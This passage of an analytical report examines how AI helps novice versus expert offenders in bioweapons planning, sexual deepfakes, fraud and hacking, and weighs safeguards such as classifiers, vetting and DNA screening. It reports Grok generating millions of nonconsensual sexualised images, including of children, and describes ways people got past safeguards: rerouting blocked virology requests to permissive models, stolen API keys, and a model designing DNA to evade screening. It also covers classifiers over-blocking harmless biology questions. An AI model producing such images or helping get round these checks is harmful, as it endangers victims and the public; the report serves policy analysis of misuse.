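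Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, according to Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, but the specialists noticed at least one technical problem that the model had missed. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

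Together, the two exercises are decent evidence that AI narrows the gap between a good biologist and a leading specialist. This is skill-levelling, but among people who already have PhDs. If the same holds for dangerous work, AI would increase what thousands of trained scientists can do without enabling people who have never worked in a laboratory to make weapons.

Anthropic also asked biosecurity and defence experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The chemists disagreed widely: two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it zero. No expert has yet given a model the top score, which indicates help comparable to a world-leading expert's. These ratings can't provide precise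 estimates because the panels were small and the experts were judging their own experience. They also measure something different from a trial with a control group.

The written observations are probably more useful. The model's plans were over-optimistic and included figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their own plans. In the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, testers likewise reported that the more expertise they had, the more they got out of it on scientific tasks. Anthropic expected that model to speed up work in biology "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts.

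In a chemistry exercise, Anthropic also found that people working outside their speciality did better with Mythos 5 than a control group using the internet. But all the participants had doctorates in chemistry, and only seven used the model, while three did not. In a biological exercise, five teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but none produced a plan free of critical gaps.

Nobody carried out these plans. The computer-based study of novices has the same weakness, but it matters less here because a trained biologist can test a plan in the laboratory and notice when it goes wrong.

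### Five cases of scientists using Claude

The Anthropic misuse report that described the hackers and the fake dating apps also covers five cases in biology, all involving working scientists, not novices. Anthropic says it doesn't assert that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The cases are hard to judge because the same research can help produce a vaccine or a weapon. In one case, scientists asked for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude's biological classifier blocked the request. The platform they were using later sent such requests to more permissive models, though Claude still did some editing for the project.

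Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research into how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical". By its own description, the help included analyzing data and suggesting and designing studies, which many scientists would not consider clerical, but Anthropic's main point is that these models couldn't do expert-level biology.

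In a third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did considerably more. In about an hour, it wrote an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses, including the central hypothesis, experiments and statistical plan. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, but the users in these cases were experts working on new molecules with plausible medical uses.

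None of these cases measures uplift. A scientist who gets a grant application in an hour has saved time, perhaps weeks, but might have written one just as good without AI. The application also doesn't show that the experiments took place or succeeded. In terms of the earlier formula, the cases are better evidence of higher output per person than of a higher ceiling.

The cases show that trained scientists find AI useful enough to get around restrictions on where they can use it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are interested in AI, not evidence of an imminent threat.

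The absence of novices from these cases proves little, because the cases are no more typical than the hacking ones. Someone who openly asks an AI for help making a weapon may be refused and give up before there is anything to describe.

### When almost all the harm comes from a few successes

An offender who gets three-fifths of the way to making a biological weapon has usually harmed nobody, unless there is a laboratory accident. In fraud, by contrast, doing somewhat better usually pays somewhat more.

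Suppose a project has five stages and does no harm until all five are complete. AI helps each of 1,000 novices get from stage one to stage three, and one expert get from stage four to stage five. The average gain is almost exactly two stages, nearly all of it among novices, but all of the harm comes from the expert. A small gain for someone close to finishing can therefore outweigh large gains for many people who still fail, so the average gain in a trial may be a poor measure of the danger.

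This argument for worrying about experts leaves out how many people in each group would try. A hypothetical country might have 10 million people with a basic science education and 10,000 with the relevant laboratory skills. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass deaths, we would expect ten such novices and 0.01 such experts. With the gains from the earlier table, AI would add 0.06 successful attacks by novices and 0.0006 by experts. AI's help to experts would therefore add more expected harm only if an expert's attack did more than 100 times as much damage as a novice's.

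An expert's attack might do that much more damage if only an expert could make something new and worse. But a contagious disease spreads without further skill from whoever released it, so a novice who managed to copy a known one could also cause a catastrophe. The table's 5% chance that a novice carries out a sound plan is also generous, because it is close to the success rate in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. If the real chance were a hundred times lower, the novices' total would fall to the experts' level.

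Governments can hire scientists who have no wish to kill people, because those scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A state programme can also supply the laboratory, materials and time that a lone novice lacks.

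Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. Saving the team a few months or helping it avoid one wrong turn might be enough, even if the AI supplies no skill the team lacks. A test of whether a model can match the world's best specialist would miss that kind of help.

Small trials of novices also can't rule out a low chance of success. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from zero to one in a thousand. A trial with 77 people using AI would then have a 93% chance of recording no successes. But if a thousand novices seriously tried with AI, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

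## Sexual deepfakes made by people with no technical skill

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation, usually without their consent. Making a biological weapon takes months of work that few people can do, but making a sexual deepfake now takes only a photograph and a short request, because AI does nearly everything else.

### From photo editing to a single photograph

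Making a convincing fake used to take a skilled photo editor. On "Adult Requests", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, people posted someone's picture and asked for a sexual version, which other users made in Photoshop. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that those users later switched to AI.

Early AI tools could put one person's face on another's body, but using them took considerable expertise. Later image models could learn to depict a particular person from about 20 clear photographs, so celebrities were still the easiest targets. Cui, Wu and Zhang explain in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) that one photograph is now enough. Users of "nudify" apps and websites only have to upload it and click a button, and some of these services charge as little as six cents an image.

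Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes posted on the 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because the earlier research included MrDeepFakes, a large site that allowed only celebrity targets. But demand for fakes of ordinary people is high. Three-quarters of the 16,876 requests on the board were for people who weren't famous, and Cui and colleagues think many requesters knew the person.

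### The Grok episode

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is part of his social network, X. Euronews (2026) reports that in summer 2025 xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, X users realised they could send Grok's public account a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok would post the result publicly.

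On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many were sexual:

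| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and used that count to estimate the total among all 4.6 million images from the period it studied, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates are compatible because CCDH covered more days and used a broader definition.

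These methods show what was in the pictures, but not whether the people shown had agreed or how many users had requested the pictures. The total would be the same whether one user made 50 requests or 50 users made one each. Still, people who already used nudify apps seem unlikely to have accounted for most of such a sudden rise.

Conger and colleagues also point out that MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made over 40 times as many sexualised images in nine days. But the MrDeepFakes videos were generally far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, so comparing the totals exaggerates the difference in harm.

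### Images of children

CCDH's sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Almost 30% of the images of children CCDH found were still on X at least a week after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

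Child-protection bodies know much less about images that people make in private. The NBC News article *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reports that the UK's Internet Watch Foundation could not search for criminal material behind Grok's paywall. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting line, was receiving reports from the public about Grok but had not studied the chatbot itself.

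Image counts also can't show how many young people make deepfakes or appear in them, because one teenager may make dozens of images of one classmate. Individual cases show how little an offender needs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. Abusers had used school yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual images of one of them.

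### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's X account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of Grok's images on X in late December and on New Year's Day showed people in minimal clothing (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Total output had also fallen from its peak, so the number of such images probably fell by more than the share did. X had apparently begun tightening its controls before it announced them. In April, NBC News still found dozens of sexualised fakes of real women on X, but far fewer than in January.

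The restrictions had much less effect on Grok's separate app and website, where people can make images privately. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and often told it that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request of this kind.

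Nobody outside the company knows how much activity moved from X to the private services. The independent analyst Genevieve Oh told NBC News that Grok probably still made more nonconsensual sexual images than all other nudify tools combined. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, alleging that Grok could still make such images.

### A dollar a picture

In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied, a seller in spring 2023 offered to make nude pictures of "any girl" for $1 each, $8 for ten or $75 for 90. The researchers argue that such services had customers because safeguards and a lack of skill still kept many people from making the images themselves. They suggest tracking these prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

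The price would need adjusting because it also depends on the cost of computing. Suppose an ordinary picture edit cost 20 cents in 2023 and a sexual deepfake cost $1, and that the prices later fell to 1 cent and 6 cents. (The prices of the ordinary edits are invented.) The deepfake became 94 cents cheaper, but 19 cents of that came from cheaper editing in general. The extra charge for a deepfake fell from 80 cents to 5. This extra charge is a better measure than the full price, though it also includes the seller's profit and any payment for legal risk.

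The real prices are too few to show a trend. The $1 price comes from one seller's advertisement, and the six-cent price is the lowest among several apps. Neither figure shows how many people paid.

Prices also tend to depend on the tool with the weakest safeguards that buyers can easily find. If an app with no safeguards charges six cents, stricter refusals at a large AI company will hardly raise the price. They may still reduce the number of images, because many people who would type a request into X won't look for an app, pay for it and trust it with their details. The Grok figures are consistent with this, since output on X fell sharply even though nudify apps remained available.

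Some suppliers charge nothing, but their users may have to wait or may never get an image. People on the 4chan board often got images free, but Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests to a result. The true share of requests fulfilled is probably higher, because their face-matching program missed some results. A useful index would therefore include waiting time and failed requests as well as price.

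### Why newcomers matter most

People who make sexual deepfakes avoid most of the obstacles that limit other offenders. A fraudster has to deceive the victim and then move the money, but someone making a deepfake needs neither the victim's cooperation nor a bank account. The victim may never find out. Anyone can see whether the picture is convincing, and a failed attempt takes a few seconds. If each request had an 82% chance of success, as in the first Reuters test, and attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time.

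When success is this easy, technical skill adds little to a person's chance of making one image. The number of offenders depends mainly on how many people want such images and what stops them from asking. Suppose 100 people would like a sexual fake of someone they know. Two might learn photo editing to make it, 10 might pay a stranger a dollar for it, and 40 might type a free request into an app they already use. There would then be 20 times as many offenders as when photo editing was the only option, even though nobody had learned a new skill.

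Grok may also have made the behaviour seem acceptable. Users saw others doing it in public while the network's owner joked about it. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudify tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. The effects of easier access and publicity are hard to separate because both arrived at nearly the same time.

Fear of punishment could still deter people. British users can face prosecution for making such images. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. But when there are millions of images, a few cases barely change each user's risk of being punished.

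There is also weak evidence that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law that makes it a crime to publish such images, did not deter people at first. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that after Congress passed the act, the 4chan board received more posts than their comparison predicted until about 19 May (p = 0.10). Some of the extra posts may have come from users of MrDeepFakes, which closed on 4 May.

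### Novices and their suppliers

Some people in this trade still adapt open-weight models, run websites or make images for others, which takes skills that most users lack. Cui and colleagues found 61 named users on the 4chan board who had each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 20.7% of the material, and the busiest posted 780 items in 41 days. But 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so the rest of the material could have come from a few other prolific suppliers or from thousands of occasional ones.

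The named suppliers also encouraged others. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to them, though some of those requests might otherwise have appeared elsewhere on the board. Seventeen of the 61 named suppliers gave technical advice, and some used their free images to advertise paid work. A few asked for the victim's name and relationship to the requester, which can make an image more damaging by tying it to the victim's life.

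Many users would apparently prefer not to depend on suppliers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan, found that 75% of requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Suppliers probably remain more important for video, which needs more powerful computers.

By number of images, novices almost certainly account for most of the harm. At the height of the Grok episode, users produced about as many sexualised images of women every six minutes as the busiest 4chan supplier posted in 41 days. The average item on the 4chan board would have to do about 75 times as much harm as the average sexualised Grok image for the board's six-week total to match those nine days on Grok. An explicit video of a named person might be that much worse than a bikini picture, but 75 times seems high for an average. But the board is only one source of specialist material, and the total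 output of nudify apps is unknown.

Every image a novice gets from a service also depends on the provider, so the same harm can count towards both the novice and the provider. A more useful measure is how many fewer images there would be if one of them stopped. If one Grok user stopped, there might be a handful fewer. The 4chan board would have had up to 780 fewer without its busiest supplier, unless someone else had filled the requests. When X restricted Grok, the number probably fell by hundreds of thousands a day.

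Novices therefore commit most of the offences, but a few suppliers largely determine how many novices can do so. In January 2026 the most important supplier was a mainstream technology company, not a criminal expert. Oregon and Virginia allege that the company deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. In April, after NBC News published its findings, X said that it prohibits using its tools to undress real people and that xAI has extensive safeguards against this.

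## Which safeguards stop which offenders

A safeguard discourages crime by making at least one term of the economic model worse for the offender. Some safeguards work inside the AI system, for instance by refusing a request. Others work outside it, so they also hinder offenders who never use AI.

| Safeguard | What it mainly changes | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Cost of learning, success rate | Novices, who have to ask for the dangerous parts |
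| Account bans | Running costs | Novices, who earn little |
| Vetted access | Success rate on hard targets | Offenders without credentials |
| Withholding a model | Success rate on hard targets | Experts, and novices too if the model needs little direction |
| Limits on open-weight releases | Running costs, cost of learning | Anyone whom commercial services refuse or ban |
| Payment delays and bank liability | Money kept per success | Everyone who takes money through banks |
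| DNA order screening | Success rate | Anyone who has to buy DNA |
| Faster patching | Success rate | Attackers who rely on known flaws |
| Police action against criminal services | Running costs, cost of learning | Novices who rent their tools |

### Refusals and classifiers

People keep finding ways around refusals, so companies also use classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from 2024 with four layers:

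- Access controls set which safeguards apply to which customers.
- Classifiers check each request, and check the answer while the model is still writing it.
- Slower monitoring looks for threats afterwards. A cheap model might scan everything and pass suspicious conversations to a better one.
- Staff look for new ways around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and retrain the classifiers to recognise them.

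If three layers each missed 20% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.8% of those requests would get past all three. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because wording that gets past one classifier may get past another.

Refusals hinder novices most because a novice has to ask for help with everything, including the parts that look dangerous. If a project has ten parts and a classifier blocks the two most obviously harmful ones, a novice can't finish it, but an expert who can do those two alone still gets help with the other eight.

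A developer can also hinder expert bad actors by blocking a wider range of requests. Anthropic does this in biology, where its classifiers limited some trained scientists to weaker models. But blocking more requests also stops more legitimate researchers.

Anthropic looks at what people ask for rather than at their skill, because Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was a weak guide to how risky their use of AI was. Its most capable models have safeguards that immediately block prohibited hacking requests, such as those to develop ransomware. Some requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, and Anthropic sends the riskier of these through a vetting programme.

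OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). This spares ordinary users the extra refusals, but it works only while OpenAI can recognise the flagged person. Someone who opens a new account may no longer be flagged.

### Account bans and stolen access

A ban raises an offender's running costs. In the invented fraud example, a novice with AI makes $1,200 a month, $200 more than the legal job pays. If each ban costs $100 in lost work and new accounts, two bans a month cancel out that extra $200, so the novice has no financial reason to start. An expert who loses 20 accounts at $100 each loses $2,000 of $80,000.

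Offenders can avoid bans by using someone else's account. Businesses that build products on an AI model access it with a key, which works like a password, and any use of the key is billed to their account. Anthropic describes a criminal trade in these keys. Thieves find keys that customers have published by mistake, or steal them from companies they have hacked. Brokers then sell the keys, often to fraudulent resellers who offer cheap access to AI and switch to a new key when the old one runs out.

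A stolen key is valuable in itself. The victim also pays for the computing, and the thief's activity looks like the victim's. The hacktivist who attacked political organisations used stolen keys for the whole month-long campaign. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Stolen access gets novices past some safeguards but not others. A novice with a stolen key can evade a ban or a check on the account holder's identity. The key also defeats a system that is stricter with flagged users, at least until the account's activity changes enough to attract attention. Refusals and classifiers still apply, unless the key belongs to an organisation that has permission to work with fewer of them.

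Stolen keys have apparently not given anyone access to models that Anthropic withholds. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, the attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

The people in these cases had the skill to steal keys themselves. A novice would probably have to buy access from a reseller, who may be dishonest. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. The price of access also matters more to a novice than to an expert. In the fraud example, the novice can spend up to $200 a month on access before legal work pays better, while the expert could spend thousands.

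For now, resold access seems to help experts more. It gives a novice a working account, but usually not the answers the model refuses to give.

### Vetting users and withholding models

A company can relax its safeguards for users it has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and hacking. Mythos blocks less of this work, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models it released in November, with separate application programmes for biology and cybersecurity.

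Vetting also raises the expected punishment, since an offender who passes has told the company who they are. It should work well against a novice with no relevant job but is less reliable against a trained scientist in a state weapons programme, who may have a respectable employer and a project that looks like vaccine research.

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, and in that case someone illicitly copied a model's abilities. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 while Fable 5 came out only in June, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

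Withholding a model altogether keeps it from both offenders and defenders. Anthropic does this for limited periods. Guru and colleagues say the company studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely, so that it can design safeguards first.

Experts are better placed to use a stronger model on harder targets, but withholding it may deny novices nearly as much if it can do much more than earlier models without human help. GPT-6 Astra, for example, broke into the AI Security Institute's well-protected test network on its own, which an earlier model had always failed to do.

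None of these measures works once people can download the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't ban a user, update a classifier or check anyone's identity, and people can modify the model so that it stops refusing. The developer can't take it back either. Similarly, the attack program ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it. Developers can reliably limit an open-weight model only before its release, by keeping the files private or releasing a less capable version.

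### How companies define danger by skill

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out which abilities make a model dangerous enough to need more protection. In biology, both define the danger partly by the skill of the person the model could help, as their definitions below show. OpenAI's tiers 2 and 3 largely match the levels it calls High and Critical elsewhere.

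| Level | Whom the model could help | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use new ones |
| OpenAI biology, tier 2 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Create known threats |
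| OpenAI biology, tier 3 | An expert, or anyone if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| OpenAI hacking, tier 2 | Small organisations | Attack on a larger scale |
| OpenAI hacking, tier 3 | Anyone, if the model needs only a goal | Attack well-defended targets |

At CB-1, Anthropic applies classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against model theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and suggest ways for governments to detect such threats early. It thinks the whole industry should have stronger safeguards and security at CB-2, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal a model, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

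OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as opening new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach either level, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

Someone with a science degree is not a complete beginner, so these thresholds cover people partway between novices and experts. They also don't specify how many of them must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices seriously tried, we would expect 0.1 successes in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

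OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI of 2023 as a baseline for CB-2. A fixed baseline keeps a threshold from becoming harder to reach as other AI systems improve. But it can't show how much difference one company's safeguards make now, because an offender might get the same help from a competitor's model.

The companies act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's September system card treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly because of its performance on written tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, while experts averaged 0.22. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that such scores may overstate what a beginner could do at the bench, although that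 trial used much older models.

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold, partly because the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. But specialists are most likely to catch such mistakes, so a model below the threshold can still help them, as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5. The company gave both models the wider biology safeguards anyway.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's case for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 is based mostly on the model's failures of judgement and originality in exercises with human testers.

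OpenAI's top risk level for hacking, Critical, hardly depends on the user's skill, because it describes a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws or plan a new kind of attack without human direction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions for signs of danger. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later with stronger safeguards.

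A company may therefore still release a model that reaches the highest danger level. The rules may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

Most fraud and all sexual deepfakes fall outside these thresholds. The severe harms in OpenAI's governance framework include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Investment fraud costs Americans far more than $1 billion a year, but the losses are spread across tens of thousands of separate cases. Companies deal with such crimes through their ordinary usage rules.

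### Controls outside the model

Banks can reduce how much money offenders keep by delaying payments, which works if the victim discovers the fraud before the delay ends. Someone who gets a distress call in a relative's cloned voice may speak to the real relative within hours, so holding the payment for a day could save the money. A romance-baiting victim may trust the scammer for months, so a short delay helps only if the bank uses it to persuade the victim not to pay.

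Making banks liable for fraud losses gives them a reason to prevent fraud. In October 2024, Britain began requiring payment companies to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving companies each paying half. Charging the receiving bank is useful because it can close the accounts where fraudsters collect money, and a shortage of such accounts is one of the main limits on fraud. Banks also gained the power that month to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days.

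A refund by itself only moves the loss from the victim to the banks. Offenders earn less only if the banks respond by stopping more payments. The British refund rule also doesn't cover cryptocurrency transfers, the usual form of payment in romance-baiting.

Warning victims may help in cases where banks can't. The FBI estimates that its operation to warn victims of cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented losses equal to about 4% of what victims reported losing to these scams in 2024 and 2025.

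In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the genes of dangerous organisms. This affects both novices and scientists, unless they can make the DNA themselves, as a state laboratory might. If screening stopped nine in ten dangerous orders, the chance of success with AI would fall from 0.85% to 0.085% for the hypothetical novice in the biology section, and from 36% to 3.6% for the trained scientist.

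AI may weaken DNA screening. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would get past screening and still form a dangerous virus, and the model met all the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic concludes that its models can evade some screening criteria, but not reliably. It also doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

Installing updates that fix security flaws faster lowers the success rate of hacking. Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a company takes 30 days to install the fix, so it is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 28 days. Installing the fix within a week would cut it to five days.

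Patching works against any attacker who relies on known flaws, whether a novice or an established gang. The British cyber agency found that ordinary good security would stop nearly all the AI-driven attacks it had seen, which suggests that most attackers rely on known flaws. Experts who find unknown flaws, as the Changsha group did, keep their advantage until someone else finds those flaws too. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, partly to help defenders find flaws first.

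Police hinder novices when they shut down the criminal services that novices rent. In December 2018, an FBI-led operation closed 15 websites that sold attacks to overload other people's sites, which customers could buy without any technical skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that the operation cut such attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Closing individual services had briefer effects.

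After a criminal market is disrupted, its customers and sellers often move elsewhere, as sellers on the money-laundering market Huione did. Police action may also become less effective if AI agents let novices do the work themselves instead of renting criminal services.

### Comparing two safeguards

The fraud example can show how the best safeguard depends on the mix of offenders. Safeguard A, which resembles a good set of refusals, cancels all of the novice's gain from AI and a quarter of the expert's. Safeguard B, which resembles stricter payment controls, cuts every offender's takings by 40%. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the number of offenders is fixed.

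| Monthly takings | AI, no safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One novice | $1,200 | $400 | $720 |
| One expert | $80,000 | $70,000 | $48,000 |
| One expert and 100 novices | $200,000 | $110,000 | $120,000 |
| One expert and 20 novices | $104,000 | $78,000 | $62,400 |

With 100 novices per expert, A prevents more theft. With 20, B does. If n is the number of novices per expert, the two are equally good when:

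400n + 70,000 = 720n + 48,000

This gives about 69 novices per expert. A is therefore the better choice against a fraud that attracts many beginners, and B is better against one that skilled gangs dominate.

Safeguard A is better when the number of novices is fixed, but B is better if they all quit. Both safeguards leave a novice with less than the $1,000 a month that the legal job pays, so either one should keep out newcomers who could have that job. If all 100 novices quit, only the expert is left, taking $70,000 under A and $48,000 under B.

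Some novices have lower-paid legal alternatives. A person who could earn only $500 a month legally would quit under A, where fraud pays $400, but continue under B, where it pays $720. If at least 31 of the 100 are in this position and the rest quit under both, A is again the better safeguard. The better safeguard may therefore be different in a country with lower wages.

The safeguards affect different terms, so governments and companies can use both. Together, they would cut the total for one expert and 100 novices to $66,000, even if nobody quit. But B does nothing about offenders who don't want money, such as hacktivists and people who make deepfakes of classmates. The options for stopping them are safeguards on AI, protection for likely targets and a greater risk of punishment.

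### Costs to legitimate users

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless people. Suppose users ask a model a million biology questions a day, 20 of them from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 19 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones.

In the newsletter review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that Fable 5 hands users over to an older model in response to a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's hacking classifiers still block some harmless work as a precaution, though its safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

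Passing a question to a weaker model inconveniences the user less than refusing it, and vetted access lets many professionals avoid these restrictions. But vetting suits organisations with staff who can fill in applications. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may need a strong model just as much and be less likely to get it. Blocking this person could leave a flaw open for attackers, so refusals can lead to some crime as well as inconvenience.

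The case for broad blocking is strongest where one successful attack could kill many people. In biology, mistakenly blocking 5,000 harmless questions might be justified if it slightly reduced the risk of an epidemic. The same error rate would be harder to justify for a scam-letter classifier, because scam letters are often indistinguishable from ordinary writing.

### Experts who adapt and models anyone can download

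Experts are better than novices at getting around almost any safeguard. In the comparison above, if the expert recovered everything lost to A, the total with 100 novices would rise from $110,000 to $120,000, the same as under B. If the expert avoided half of B's cut, the total with 20 novices would rise from $62,400 to $78,400, slightly more than under A.

A safeguard that experts can avoid may still be worth having because it would cancel the novices' gains. Experts would also spend time getting around it that they could have spent on victims. But even if novices rarely get past the safeguard, that doesn't show it would protect a power grid from a skilled team.

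Open-weight models are a more serious problem because the best of them trail the best commercial models by only months. If that gap persists, people may be able to download a model with Astra's hacking abilities in 2027 and use it without OpenAI's monitoring or account checks.

How much those months help depends on the crime. Open-weight models are already good enough for sexual deepfakes and phishing letters, so limits on the newest models come too late. Suppliers and websites are easier to control than the models.

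In hacking, a delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before every attacker has an equally good model. If companies patched half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, fewer than 2% would still be vulnerable after six months. The delay helps only if defenders get the strong model first and use it, which is a reason to give vetted users access rather than withhold it from everyone. Established gangs may get more from a downloaded model than novices do, because running a large one takes expensive computers.

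In biology, restricting commercial models postpones the danger by some months, until open-weight models catch up. That delay is useful mainly if governments and companies use it to improve DNA screening, disease detection and vaccine production, because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new virus.
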